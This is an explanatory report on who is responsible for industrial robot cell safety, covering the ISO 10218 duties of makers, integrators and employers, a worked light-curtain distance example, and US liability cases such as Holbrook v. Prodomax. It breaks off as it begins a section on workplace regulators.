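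Later documents mostly give other reasons. The foreword to the 1999 edition attributes its changes to public comments and the subcommittee's own review. User demand also mattered between editions. Fryman (2005), in *ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety*, reported that a five-year review had left the standard unchanged, but the committee decided to publish a separate report for users who needed to program several robots inside one fence, along with answers to frequently asked questions.

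The revisions of 2006 to 2012 were driven mainly by new technology and international harmonisation. ISO's list of new requirements in Part 2 includes control-system performance, wireless pendants and robots that share a workspace with people. Fryman highlighted software that limits where a robot can move, which allows a smaller fenced area. He cited case studies suggesting savings of 30 to 40 per cent in floor space and more than $100,000 in system design. He was promoting the new edition and the association's conference, so these figures may overstate the savings, but they show what the association expected to interest its readers.

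The 1999 edition mentions injuries, though mainly in explanatory notes. One reminds assessors that "serious injuries have resulted from infrequent tasks". Another warns that people can get hurt when more than one person works around a machine, and recommends a clear view of the work area. The first minimum criterion for existing cells also addresses the weakness of the Michigan rail. The committee may well have had such cases in mind, and a foreword would not necessarily mention them.

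Accidents therefore probably influenced the safeguards in the standards more than they influenced the timing of revisions or the division of duties. The removal of employers' duties from the 2012 edition is hard to explain as a response to accidents. The Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cited in 1987 indicated that many robot accidents happen during programming, cleaning, testing and repair. Employers organise most of that work, so this evidence was a reason to keep their duties in the standard.

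## What must each party do today?

In the 2025 editions, Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the maker's robot, Part 2 covers the integrator's work, and a new American Part 3 covers the employer's use of the finished cell.

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3, 2025) announced the American edition of Parts 1 and 2 in September 2025, with prices starting at $655. Part 3 was approved on 7 October 2025, and A3 announced the complete set on 13 January 2026, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026). American experts developed Part 3 with Canadian colleagues because ISO does not write standards for users, according to the safety magazine ISHN (2026). A3 sells all three parts under one cover, so employers no longer have to find and buy a separate supplement, as they did with the 2019 technical report.

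Part 3, the employer's part, takes up about 29 pages of the American edition, based on ANSI's page counts of 403 for the whole document and 374 for Parts 1 and 2. ANSI summarises its subjects as safe operation, risk assessment and the safety of people working in the cell. Part 3 has "safety requirements" in its title, but ANSI's catalogue describes its purpose as guidance. For practical detail, employers can also use OSHA's guide for inspectors, which follows the 2012 edition.

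Parts 1 and 2 grew far more, and ISO's Part 2 went from 72 pages to 223. Some of the growth is clarification, since Nelson Shea describes the main change as stating requirements that the 2011 edition only implied. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, also attributes the growth to closer alignment with the European Machinery Directive and the absorption of separate ISO documents on subjects such as collaborative applications (*Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*).

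Companies have until about spring 2027 to adjust. Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition then, and BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) sets March 2027 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards in Europe. The new Part 1 does not apply to robots built before its publication, so integrators will put older robots into new cells for some years.

### The maker: functions, measurements and warnings

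The maker's largest new task is to meet the expanded requirements for safety functions, which are control functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping the robot when a gate opens. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in the 2025 edition, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. She expects every robot maker, including her own employer, to have gaps to fill.

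ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* distinguishes several kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, while a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the new edition also calls for a safety function for a normal stop, for example at the end of a shift. This function must stop the robot safely, without the robot dropping its load, and should discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

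Other functions limit the arm's speed, its range of movement, or the time and distance it needs to stop. A start interlock prevents the robot from restarting unexpectedly. In a monitored standstill, the arm stays powered but motionless, and any movement triggers an immediate stop. ISO clauses also cover how reliably safety functions must work and how they must detect their own faults.

The maker supplies these functions, but somebody else usually chooses the values. A speed limit does not protect anyone until the integrator sets it for a particular layout, perhaps at 400 millimetres per second. Both parts of the standard therefore have a clause on setting the parameters of safety functions.

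Makers also have to measure their robots' stopping time and stopping distance. The annex to Part 1 that covers these measurements is normative, so makers must follow it to comply with the standard. Another normative annex gives a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. Class I is one of two classes that ISO introduced to match functional safety requirements to the robot.

The maker's remaining duty is to provide information for use, which means the instructions, limits and warnings that a supplier passes to the next party. ISO lists the subjects of the maker's handbook, including intended use, installation, stopping, maintenance, and changing or adding components. The list also includes how to move the arm without drive power, which rescuers need to know if the arm has pinned someone. At the Michigan die-casting plant in 1984, colleagues lost time because they could not move the robot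 with its pendant.

Nelson Shea gives an example of how demanding this duty can be. Some robots stand on a track, called an external axis, that moves the whole base. If the arm moves at its speed limit while the track is moving, the tool can travel faster than the limit. Makers must now explain to integrators how to apply the robot's safety functions to the combined motion. She calls this a "head scratcher" but is sure that makers can do it.

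Part 1 limits the maker's duty to intended use and to specified kinds of misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Part 2 applies the same test to what the integrator could foresee. The difference matters when a worker reaches over a low fence to free a jammed workpiece. The maker of a bare arm knows nothing about the fence or the workpieces, but the integrator chose the fence's height and the workpieces' path.

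### The integrator: from task list to handbook

The integrator starts with the risk assessment. According to OSHA, the integrator must make sure someone completes and documents the assessment before commissioning, and must give the results to the employer. OSHA also recommends involving the workers who will use the cell. They are likely to know, for instance, how often a part jams and what people do about it.

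OSHA's method begins with the cell's intended use, along with unusual sequences and misuse that the assessor can reasonably expect. The team then lists tasks, which must include more than production. OSHA gives the example of replacing the lamp above the cell, and it counts passers-by among the people at risk. Every team member signs the result, or the document records that they agreed.

The layout and safeguards come next. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has clauses on preventing people from being trapped inside the safeguarded space, protecting the perimeter, keeping minimum distances between safeguards and hazards, and preventing a restart while someone is still inside. The Michigan cell's steel pole and gaps in the rail would have raised problems under at least the clauses on trapping and the perimeter. A normative annex specifies how reliable each safety function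 in the cell must be.

Neither part covers the hazards of handling molten metal or acids, or of working in a potentially explosive atmosphere. An integrator building a cell for a foundry has to look elsewhere for requirements on those hazards.

The integrator must then verify that the cell matches its specification, for example that the speed limit in the controller is the one in the design. The integrator must also validate the finished cell, which means checking that it protects people in actual use. ISO's list of things to check includes guards, protective devices and safety settings.

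ISO's 2020 draft had two normative, or binding, annexes: one on methods of verification and validation, and a shorter one on safety function information. Both are only informative, or advisory, in the final edition. The main text still requires checking the cell and passing on information, but integrators have more freedom in how they do so. This helps an integrator with an unusual cell, but makes it harder for an employer to judge whether the integrator has done enough.

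Finally, the integrator writes a handbook for the whole cell. Nelson Shea advises employers to read the standard's clause on information for use, because it describes everything they should receive. The handbook must explain the cell's intended use, limits of motion, installation requirements and initial setup. It should also contain training recommendations. ISO's list of topics also includes emergencies, maintenance, tools, hazardous energy and dismantling.

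An employer that builds its own cell has to write the handbook too. The handbook helps the company's own staff, because the engineer who designed the cell may have left by the time a technician needs to know why the light curtain is where it is.

### The contract and the acceptance test

The compliance clause OSHA describes for the integrator's contract cites the 2012 edition of R15.06, which lacks the new cybersecurity requirements. A contract written today should cite the 2025 edition instead. It should also specify Part 2, because Part 3 covers the buyer's own duties.

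On delivery day, an employer can check documents more easily than a general promise to comply. OSHA lists what a thorough review should cover, including the risk assessment, electrical and mechanical drawings, manuals, training material, reviews of the safety-related controls and results of sensor tests. The contract can require the integrator to hand over each of these before final payment. OSHA also says the employer should require the integrator to train workers on the risk assessment before commissioning, or else train them itself.

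Before the first start-up, the integrator runs site acceptance tests and the employer verifies them. The tests check that the cell works with the site's power supply, neighbouring machines and environment, which may differ from those in the integrator's workshop.

OSHA points out that some protective measures exist only in the robot's software. Looking at the cell will reveal a missing fence panel but not a wrong speed limit, so someone has to open the safety configuration on the display and compare it with the design. OSHA recommends that trained professionals do this. A small employer may not have any, but OSHA notes that outside companies often provide testing services.

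The employer can also use the acceptance test to record the safety settings, the measured stopping time and the position of each safeguard, so that later inspectors have a baseline to compare the cell with.

### The employer: training, lockout, checks and changes

After acceptance, the employer is responsible for keeping the cell compliant. OSHA expects workers to be trained before they start on the cell and to show that they can do their jobs safely. Training should also cover people who do not operate the robot but may pass the perimeter guarding, such as cleaners and warehouse staff. OSHA also expects employers to be able to explain which measure protects against which hazard.

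The employer has to make sure that workers apply lockout/tagout during repairs and maintenance. Some jobs, such as finding a fault in a movement, need the power on. For these jobs, the robot should be in manual mode, where some of the usual safeguards may not be active.

One accident in OSHA's guide shows how lockout overlaps with the duties of the other companies. A maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. OSHA lists three possible causes. Nobody had applied lockout properly, which is the employer's responsibility. Turning on the power made the robot move, which the design of the electrical system should have prevented. The switch was too easy to reach or operate, which is a layout problem. Correcting any one might have prevented the injury.

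Periodic checks are meant to catch gradual or unnoticed changes. OSHA tells employers to test how well the robot stops, whether the safety distances are still appropriate and whether the safety functions still have the right settings. It also recommends keeping records of the results.

A checksum, a short code that the controller calculates from its safety settings, makes the last of these checks quicker. If a technician raises the speed limit from 400 to 600 millimetres per second, the code changes. An inspector who wrote down the code at acceptance can compare it with the one on the display in a few seconds instead of going through every setting.

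The code shows that a setting has changed, but not which one or whether the change is dangerous, so the employer also needs a saved copy of the approved settings. The code can still match when a brake is worn or someone has moved a fence.

OSHA tells employers to review the risk assessment whenever the robot application changes, and to assess new or modified tasks before anyone performs them. This is probably the easiest duty to miss, because many changes do not look like safety decisions. A production manager may see a faster cycle or a bigger workpiece as a matter of output. OSHA also warns that pressure to resume production can lead people to skip critical steps.

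An employer that alters a cell may be doing an integrator's work, in which case Part 2 applies to the alteration. In Europe, a large enough change can also make the employer legally the manufacturer.

### The new cybersecurity duties

ISO lists cybersecurity among the main additions to both parts, but only as far as it affects safety. The standard covers an intruder raising a robot's speed limit, because that defeats a safeguard without physical tampering, but not the theft of production data.

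A3's announcement describes cybersecurity "guidance", but an engineer who has lectured on robot security writes in ELE Times that the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. The standard refers to IEC TS 63074, a specification on security for safety-related control systems, which relies on the IEC 62443 series for industrial control systems. The engineer also mentions a long-running dispute over whether safety standards should cover security at all.

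The maker's and integrator's handbooks must both cover cybersecurity. The integrator's must also cover remote interventions, such as a supplier logging in to adjust a program. The employer then does much of the daily work, deciding who has passwords and when to install updates.

A system that relies on a handover is poorly suited to security, because a robot's controller can become unsafe overnight when a researcher finds a flaw in its software. A fence that was strong enough at acceptance, by contrast, will usually still be strong enough a year later if nobody damages it. The maker is likely to hear about a software flaw first, but it may not know which factories have the robot, and the integrator may have finished its contract years ago. A handbook written at delivery cannot contain the warning, so the maker, integrator and employer need a way to stay in contact.

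### A light curtain in the wrong place

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how these duties depend on one another. A robot arm lifts metal castings from a conveyor onto a pallet, and an operator enters the cell through an opening with a light curtain across it. When the operator breaks the beams, the robot stops. The curtain must be far enough from the arm that the arm stops before the operator can reach it.

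ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning safeguards, provides the method. In simplified form, leaving out any extra allowances that a particular cell may need, the calculation is:

minimum distance = (approach speed × total stopping time) + reach allowance

The approach speed is 1,600 millimetres per second, a brisk walk. The reach allowance is 128 millimetres, for the distance a hand can travel through the beams before the curtain detects it. The curtain and the safety controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to come to rest, so the total stopping time is 0.6 seconds.

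(1,600 × 0.6) + 128 = 1,088 millimetres

Floor space is expensive, so the integrator puts the light curtain exactly 1,088 millimetres from the nearest point the arm can reach. The whole installation is correct on the day of acceptance.

A year later, the castings start slipping, and a technician replaces the 4-kilogram gripper with a stronger one that weighs 9 kilograms. ISO defines payload as everything attached to the arm, including the gripper and the workpiece. With an 8-kilogram casting, the payload rises from 12 to 17 kilograms. The maker rates the arm for 20 kilograms, so the technician sees no problem.

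But with the heavier load, the arm needs 0.7 seconds to stop instead of 0.5, so the total stopping time rises to 0.8 seconds.

(1,600 × 0.8) + 128 = 1,408 millimetres

The curtain is now 320 millimetres too close to the robot, the distance a person covers in the extra 0.2 seconds. An operator who walks in with an arm outstretched could reach the robot while it is still moving. Breaking the beams still stops the robot, so a test that only checks whether it stops will not reveal the problem.

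Each number in the calculation has a different source, and most of them can change after delivery.

| Number | Who supplies it | Who uses it | Who rechecks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach speed: 1,600 mm/s | ISO 13855 | Integrator | Employer, if people start to approach the cell differently |
| Reach allowance: 128 mm | Integrator, from ISO 13855 and the curtain maker's data | Integrator | Employer, if it replaces the curtain with another model |
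| Reaction of curtain and controls: 0.1 s | Curtain maker and suppliers of the controls | Integrator | Employer, after replacing any of these components |
| Stopping time of the arm: 0.5 s | Robot maker, then the integrator's own measurement on site | Integrator | Employer, at periodic checks and after a change of tool, workpiece or speed |
| Distance of the curtain: 1,088 mm | Integrator | Employer, which keeps the curtain in place | Employer, whenever any other number changes |

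The maker's stopping data were accurate, and the integrator's calculation was right for the original gripper. The employer may have trained its operators well and inspected the light curtain every month. The operator is still unprotected because the technician did not tell whoever looks after the safety calculation about the new gripper.

The technician may not have known that the message mattered. If the integrator's handbook gives only the distance, readers can't tell that it depends on a 12-kilogram payload. One more sentence would help: "This distance is valid for a payload of up to 12 kg at the programmed speed; measure the stopping time again after any change." The integrator can write that sentence only if the maker has explained how stopping time varies with load, and the sentence helps only if the employer gives the technician the handbook.

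The checksum might not reveal the problem either. If the technician changed the gripper without touching the controller, the settings and the checksum stay the same. If the technician entered the new payload, the checksum changes only if it covers the payload setting. A function that limits stopping time could slow the arm to compensate, but a controller that still has the old payload value may miscalculate how long the arm needs to stop.

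Measuring the stopping time would reveal the problem. An annual measurement could still leave operators exposed for months, so the employer should also require a measurement after every tool change, before production resumes. The employer could then move the curtain back by at least 320 millimetres, slow the arm until it again stops within 0.5 seconds, or find a lighter gripper.

The integrator could also have left a margin at the start by placing the curtain 1,500 millimetres away, which would still have been far enough after the change. But the extra 412 millimetres would have taken up floor space to guard against a change that might never happen, and an even heavier gripper could have made that distance too short as well.

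## Who pays when a robot injures a worker?

In the United States, the employer or its insurer normally pays first, whether or not anyone was at fault. The worker generally cannot sue the employer for more, but can sue the companies that made the robot or built the cell. Those companies may then dispute which of them must pay under their contracts.

### Benefits without fault

Workers' compensation covers an injured employee's medical costs and part of any lost wages, and pays death benefits to the family of a worker who dies. In return, employees give up the right to sue their employer, a rule lawyers call exclusivity. Benefits are more certain than damages and usually arrive sooner, but they generally don't cover pain or grief.

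An employer can still dispute a claim. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in a robot cell at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan, in July 2015. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, paid benefits to her husband, William, until April 2016, when it argued that she had been acting outside the scope of her employment. He complained to the state's compensation agency, and Ventra settled for $125,000, according to *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a November 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. State regulators had separately proposed a $7,000 fine, CBS News reported in *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*.

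The exceptions to exclusivity are narrow and differ from state to state. Michigan lets an employee sue only for an intentional tort, meaning the employer meant to injure someone, or knew that an injury was certain and wilfully ignored it. An employer that knows about a gap in a fence and hopes nobody walks through it is careless but has not committed an intentional tort. California has an exception for employers that knowingly remove a guard from a power press or fail to install one. This would rarely help a robot technician, because the exception covers only machines that shape material with a die.

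Tesla is relying on exclusivity in a California lawsuit. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot at Tesla's Fremont factory in July 2023. His complaint alleges that the arm released with the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds, threw him to the floor and knocked him unconscious. Tesla had earlier taken the robot off its Model 3 assembly line, according to *Tesla Factory Technician Sues for $51M After Injury Incurred During Robot Disassembly* (Pierce, 2025). The complaint says that the area where the two men were working was not designated for such equipment. Hinterdobler sued Tesla and FANUC for $51 million in July 2025. Manufacturing Dive reported that the case moved to federal court that September and that Tesla then sought dismissal. No ruling on Tesla's request appears to be public as of December 2026. If Tesla succeeds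 on exclusivity, FANUC could be left as the only defendant, even though part of the complaint concerns what Tesla did with the robot.

Because exclusivity generally bars injured workers from suing their employer, they sue makers and integrators instead, even when the employer made the worst mistake. If a worker wins damages from one of them, the employer's insurer can usually claim repayment from those damages for the benefits it provided. An employer can therefore cause most of an accident and pay less than a supplier that was only slightly at fault.

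### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Ventra's plant made trailer hitch assemblies for Ford pickup trucks. Its affiliate Flex-N-Gate held the contract with Ford, bought robots from the Japanese maker FANUC, and hired a Canadian integrator, Prodomax, to turn them into assembly lines.

*Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 20 September 2021) describes the line as six enclosed zones separated by walls that could rise and fall. During production the walls stayed partly lowered so that robots could pass parts across. A robot from zone 130 put hitch assemblies into fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them. A robot from zone 150 then reached over the wall and took the welded assemblies away to cool.

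Anyone entering a zone first had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the rest of the line kept running. The worker then had to put a tagged lock on the open door so that nobody could close it.

On 7 July 2015, a hitch assembly sat crookedly in its fixture. The zone 150 robot could not lift it and stopped while stretched across the wall between zones 150 and 140. The parties agreed that Holbrook then probably shut down zone 150, went in, and climbed over the wall into zone 140, where she had to stand to free the robot with its teach pendant. The procedure was to leave zone 150, walk to the zone 140 door and press the button there. The wall could not rise because the robot was lying across it, and it was only 37 inches high when measured from a platform in front of it.

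Because nobody had pressed the button for zone 140, its robots still had power and its wall on the zone 130 side stayed down. Sensors in zone 140 detected whether a fixture was empty, but they were so sensitive that a part could register as missing if it moved four millimetres. That seems to have happened after Holbrook moved the robot. A robot from zone 130 brought in the next hitch assembly and crushed her head against the one already there. The zone 140 robots then tried to weld the new part and burned her face.

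Within hours of the accident, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening one door would shut down all the zones involved. If the line had worked that way from the start, the robots in zones 130 and 140 would have stopped when Holbrook opened the door to zone 150, and her climb would probably have been harmless.

Press coverage, by contrast, typically blamed the robot, as in IBTimes UK's *'Rogue robot' blamed for crushing human colleague to death at Michigan factory*. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a list of the legal news service's stories on the case, includes a "wayward robot" in 2017 and a "faulty robot" in a report on the September 2021 ruling. The family's complaint encouraged this. It alleged that the robot from section 130 "should have never entered section 140", according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman’s Death*.

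But entering zone 140 was that robot's job. It followed its program, using an incorrect sensor reading. The complaint also objected that the robot tried to load a fixture that was already full, which was closer to the later evidence. The "rogue robot" account suggests that the arm's maker was responsible, but the low wall, the oversensitive sensors and the zone-by-zone shutdown were all part of the line's design.

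### Why robot makers often drop out

William Holbrook's 2017 complaint named FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric as makers of the robots, alongside Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax. One robot maker's engineer joined an informal inspection of the site and saw that none of the company's robots were near where Wanda Holbrook died. The judge dismissed the claims against that company in 2019, before the formal exchange of evidence had begun, according to Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019). FANUC left the case in June 2021 "by stipulation", meaning that the parties agreed to end the claims against it. It is not clear from this whether FANUC paid anything.

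FANUC would have had a good defence. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the usual rule in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A restatement is not law, but courts often follow it. Under section 5, a component supplier is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

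A maker that sells an arm with a weak brake is liable when the brake fails. If the brake is sound but the integrator leaves a gap in the fence, the maker is liable only if its own engineers helped to design the cell. The Restatement's comments add that technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation. Even so, the rule gives makers some reason to stay out of the design of customers' cells. Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, suggested in 1986 that makers should act as consultants to small companies installing used robots.

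The finished product's manufacturer gets no such protection. It effectively takes on liability for defects in any component it builds into its product, according to National Law Review's *How Far Is Too Far?*. An integrator that counts as the manufacturer of a cell may therefore be liable for a maker's defective brake as well as for its own poor layout.

A New York case shows how these rules can leave a worker with nobody to sue. In 1986 General Motors bought a gantry loading system for its Tonawanda plant, with grippers that travel along an overhead frame. The German company that designed it supplied a fence whose gates stopped the machine when opened. GM later installed a sliding gate without this interlock. In 1995 Thomas Jones, a tool setter, went behind the fence, presumably through that gate, and the gripper arms struck his head and pinned him against a pedestal.

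In *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), New York's Appellate Division dismissed the claims against Siemens and the company that wired the system because both had supplied only non-defective components. It dismissed the claims against the system's designer because the system had been safe until GM modified it. GM was not a defendant, although the safety regulator had fined it. A 2007 decision about a worker named Donald Schuler indicates that New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal in *Jones*. The Appellate Division cited *Jones* in that decision when it dismissed the claims against another supplier, whose sound components had not contributed to the accident.

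The result in *Jones* fits the division of duties in the standards, because the employer made the dangerous change and only the employer could have prevented it. But none of GM's fine went to Jones, and any compensation benefits he received would have been the same if GM had not altered the fence.

### When a control program is a product

The Holbrook estate's main complaint was about the programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that set when the robots moved and how much of the line stopped when a door opened. The estate argued that Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate had been negligent in not programming the controller to shut down every zone whenever a door opened.

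Both companies replied that the program was a product. Product liability can be stricter than ordinary negligence, but Michigan's 1995 product liability statute favours defendants. When it applies, it replaces a separate negligence claim and caps some damages, unless the defendant was grossly negligent. The estate therefore argued that the program was not a product.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan sided with the companies. Michigan's statute defines a product to include all its component parts. Judge Jarbou reasoned that the assembly line was a product and the program was an essential part of it, because the robots would not have moved in a coordinated way without the program. She also accepted that the program was part of the line's design. The estate objected that the programming took place only after installation in the factory, but she considered this irrelevant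 because the program still determined how the line functioned.

The ruling left no claims against Flex-N-Gate. The judge had ruled out the negligence claim, and the product claims could not continue because both sides now agreed that the company was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under the statute.

A year earlier, Flex-N-Gate had tried to get out of the suit with a different argument. It said the estate could blame it only by treating it and Ventra as one company, in which case exclusivity would protect both. The judge rejected that argument in 2020 because the estate had found evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own employees helped to test, reassemble and accept the line. The claim lasted another ten months. Michigan defines production so broadly, to include design, assembly, inspection and testing, that a company closely involved in creating a line can escape a negligence suit over it without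 counting as its manufacturer.

The argument that won in Michigan could hurt software companies elsewhere. Two defence lawyers, Alexander and Stegmaier, thought this was the first decision to recognise software as a product under a state's product liability law, though they noted that the judge never ruled directly on the program apart from the line. They worried that software companies in other states would face liability without proof of carelessness. They also pointed out that because software is easy to change, a quick fix after an accident can make the earlier version look hard to justify. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) called the decision a possible outlier, since most courts had found that software was not a product. The Michigan ruling also depended on an unusually broad statute and on a program built into a physical machine, so it is weak authority for software sold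 by itself.

### Misuse that the supplier foresaw

The estate was now suing only Prodomax, which argued that Holbrook had caused her own death by misusing the line. Under Michigan law, a manufacturer is not liable for harm from misuse unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and a judge rather than a jury decides that question.

The estate conceded that climbing the wall was misuse. The judge found that Prodomax had actually foreseen it. Its engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people from crossing between zones in exactly this way. The wall also reached 37 inches above a platform, a height that is not hard to climb.

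Prodomax argued that no one could have expected a worker to do something so dangerous, since nobody had reported any climbing before Holbrook died. The judge answered that Prodomax's own precautions showed otherwise. Prodomax also argued that no designer can stop a user who is determined to get past the safeguards. She thought that might be true, but it belonged to a different defence, which Prodomax had not raised in its motion. That defence covers products, such as chainsaws, whose dangers a manufacturer cannot remove without ruining the product. She therefore refused to dismiss the product claims.

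The test she used came from a case about a moulding press. Steven Iliades worked with presses that had light curtains across their openings. In automatic mode, a press stopped when someone broke the beam and restarted when the beam was clear. He had been trained to switch to manual mode before removing a stuck part, and to use a grabbing tool. Instead, he left the press in automatic mode and climbed partly inside. Once he was completely behind the light curtain, the press closed on him. Part 2 of ISO 10218 addresses the same hazard in robot cells.

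The trial judge dismissed Iliades's claim, and an appeal court revived it. In *Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2018), the Michigan Supreme Court sent the case back with instructions to ask whether the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of this kind of misuse when it made the press. The manufacturer might have known because the misuse was common, or because the press itself made it foreseeable. The appeal court ruled for Iliades again, and the Michigan Supreme Court let that ruling stand in *Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2019). Iliades had not won damages, but the misuse defence could no longer block his claim.

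Two of the seven justices dissented. Justice Zahra accepted that operators often relied on the light curtain to stop the press while they removed finished parts. But he argued that climbing past it was rare and that the manufacturer had never heard of anyone doing it. In his view, a supplier might foresee a worker ignoring one precaution, but not all of them at once. He also feared that manufacturers would have less reason to add layers of protection if doing so did little to reduce their liability.

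*Holbrook* adds to that last worry, because the safeguard itself was evidence against the company that installed it. An integrator's risk assessment could likewise become evidence against the integrator. The standard requires integrators to consider foreseeable misuse, and an injured worker's lawyer could use an entry such as "worker climbs over lowered wall" to show that the integrator had foreseen the danger.

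The worry is reasonable but probably overstated. A supplier that foresees a misuse loses only one defence, and a good safeguard is evidence that the design was reasonable. Leaving the misuse out of the assessment would not help much, because the Michigan test also covers what a manufacturer should have known. The integrator is in a stronger position if the assessment lists the misuse and explains why the chosen safeguard is adequate, which would be difficult to do for a lowered wall next to a raised platform.

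### What the worker still has to prove

After September 2021, the Holbrook estate still had to show that the line was defective. A product can have a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked weld in one arm, a design defect that affects every unit, or inadequate warnings. To prove a design defect in Michigan, a plaintiff generally must show that a practical and feasible alternative was available when the product left the supplier, and that it would have prevented the harm without seriously reducing the product's usefulness.

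The reprogramming took only hours, which is strong evidence that an alternative was feasible. But the federal rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove that a product was defective, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. A plaintiff can use it to show feasibility if the defendant disputes that. Prodomax could also have argued that stopping several zones for every stuck part would reduce production, which is presumably why the line had separate zones. Judge Jarbou left this open, writing that perhaps the line "was as safe as could be reasonably expected".

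Meeting a consensus standard helps a supplier but rarely settles the case. Michigan lets juries hear that a product met generally recognised industry standards, but only as one piece of evidence. Plaintiffs also cite standards. The Holbrook complaint alleged that the cell breached OSHA, ANSI and Robotic Industries Association standards, according to TechRepublic's *Robot kills worker on assembly line, raising concerns about human-robot collaboration*. In Jones's case, an expert said that the gantry system did not comply with ANSI's robot standards. The New York Appellate Division said that those standards did not apply to the system, and that the system complied with them anyway. The court did not explain why they did not apply, but the designer had sold the system in 1986, the year the first American robot standard came out.

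Under the sophisticated-user rule, a supplier may not have to warn a buyer whose expertise should reveal the danger. A car plant with a team of robot engineers is more likely to count as sophisticated than a small workshop with its first robot. Alexander and Stegmaier doubt that software providers will have this defence. In Jones's case, the New York judges relied on the simpler rule that nobody has to warn about an open and obvious danger. A case about the steel pole at the Michigan die-casting plant in 1984 would have been harder to decide, because everyone could see the pole but the operator's managers had not noticed that it could trap him.

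The jury may then have to divide the fault. In an invented case, a worker loses $2 million, and the jury finds the worker 20 per cent at fault, the employer 50 per cent and the integrator 30 per cent. Michigan juries consider everyone's fault, including that of people the worker could not sue, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. The integrator would pay $600,000. The worker would bear the employer's $1 million share, apart from whatever workers' compensation covers. Some other states can make one defendant pay every share except the worker's, so the integrator would owe $1.6 million. Litton was in roughly that position after the 1983 verdict.

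Under both rules, the employer pays only workers' compensation, even though it is half at fault. The pressure on it to prevent such accidents therefore has to come from insurance premiums, regulators or contracts.

### Moving the cost by contract

In an indemnity clause, one company promises to reimburse another for claims. The clause often comes with a duty to defend, which means paying the other company's legal bills. That duty depends on what the plaintiff alleges rather than on who was at fault, so a company may have to defend a claim that later fails.

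Flex-N-Gate's standard terms contained both promises, and it wanted Prodomax to honour them. Prodomax said the terms were never part of their contract. Judge Jarbou of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan reconstructed the deal in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, an opinion of 6 October 2021. Prodomax had submitted a detailed quotation on 1 February 2013 and attached its own terms, which did not indemnify Flex-N-Gate. Flex-N-Gate responded on 27 February with purchase orders worth about $3.5 million that cited and linked to its own terms. Prodomax accepted the next day and objected only to a payment term.

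Lawyers call this a battle of the forms. If the quotation was an offer, Flex-N-Gate accepted it by placing its order, and the indemnity clause in the order was only a proposal, to which Prodomax never expressly agreed. If the quotation was only an invitation to place an order, the order was the offer, and Prodomax accepted it with the clause included. Prodomax's document used both "offer" and "quotation" to describe itself, and the Prodomax manager who worked on it called it a "firm commercial offer" but also compared its price list to a menu. The judge left the question to a jury.

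By then the claims against Flex-N-Gate had failed, so only its legal bills were still in dispute. Prodomax would have to pay them if the clause applied. The clause had exceptions for injuries that resulted from the buyer's specifications or from poor maintenance by others, but the estate had also accused Flex-N-Gate of failing to warn Holbrook, and no exception covered that.

A signed indemnity clause applies only to the losses its wording covers. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2022) repeated that rule in a dispute over purchase orders for seat sets. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Nissan, which had paid damages to an injured driver and wanted the money back from the supplier of a car part. *Buyer must prove that a part was defective to obtain indemnity* (Klein, 2024) explains that Nissan lost because it could not prove that the part was defective and had caused the injury.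 The case concerned Tennessee law and particular contract wording, but an employer that settles with an injured worker's family could likewise have to prove that the integrator's cell was defective to recover anything.

An employer can give up some of its protection in the same way. Litton failed to recover from Ford because Ford had never expressly promised to reimburse it. An integrator that has read the *Williams* decision might ask for such a promise, especially if it expects the employer to alter the cell or skip lockout. The employer would then bear some of the cost that exclusivity otherwise spares it, but a small integrator may lack the bargaining power to get the clause from a large car-parts company.

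It is not publicly clear whether Prodomax, the integrator, ever paid Wanda Holbrook's family anything. The October 2021 opinion appears to be the last published ruling in the case, and Law360's list of stories about the case ends a few weeks earlier, with Flex-N-Gate's dismissal. Neither records a trial, verdict or settlement with Prodomax.

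## What do workplace regulators demand of employers?

Because injured workers can rarely sue their employer, much of the pressure on employers to keep a robot cell safe comes from regulators. American inspectors rely on general machinery rules. Japan has rules specific to robots, and South Korea can send the head of a company to prison.

### General rules applied to robots

OSHA inspectors mainly use two rules that cover all kinds of machines, plus one broad clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970.

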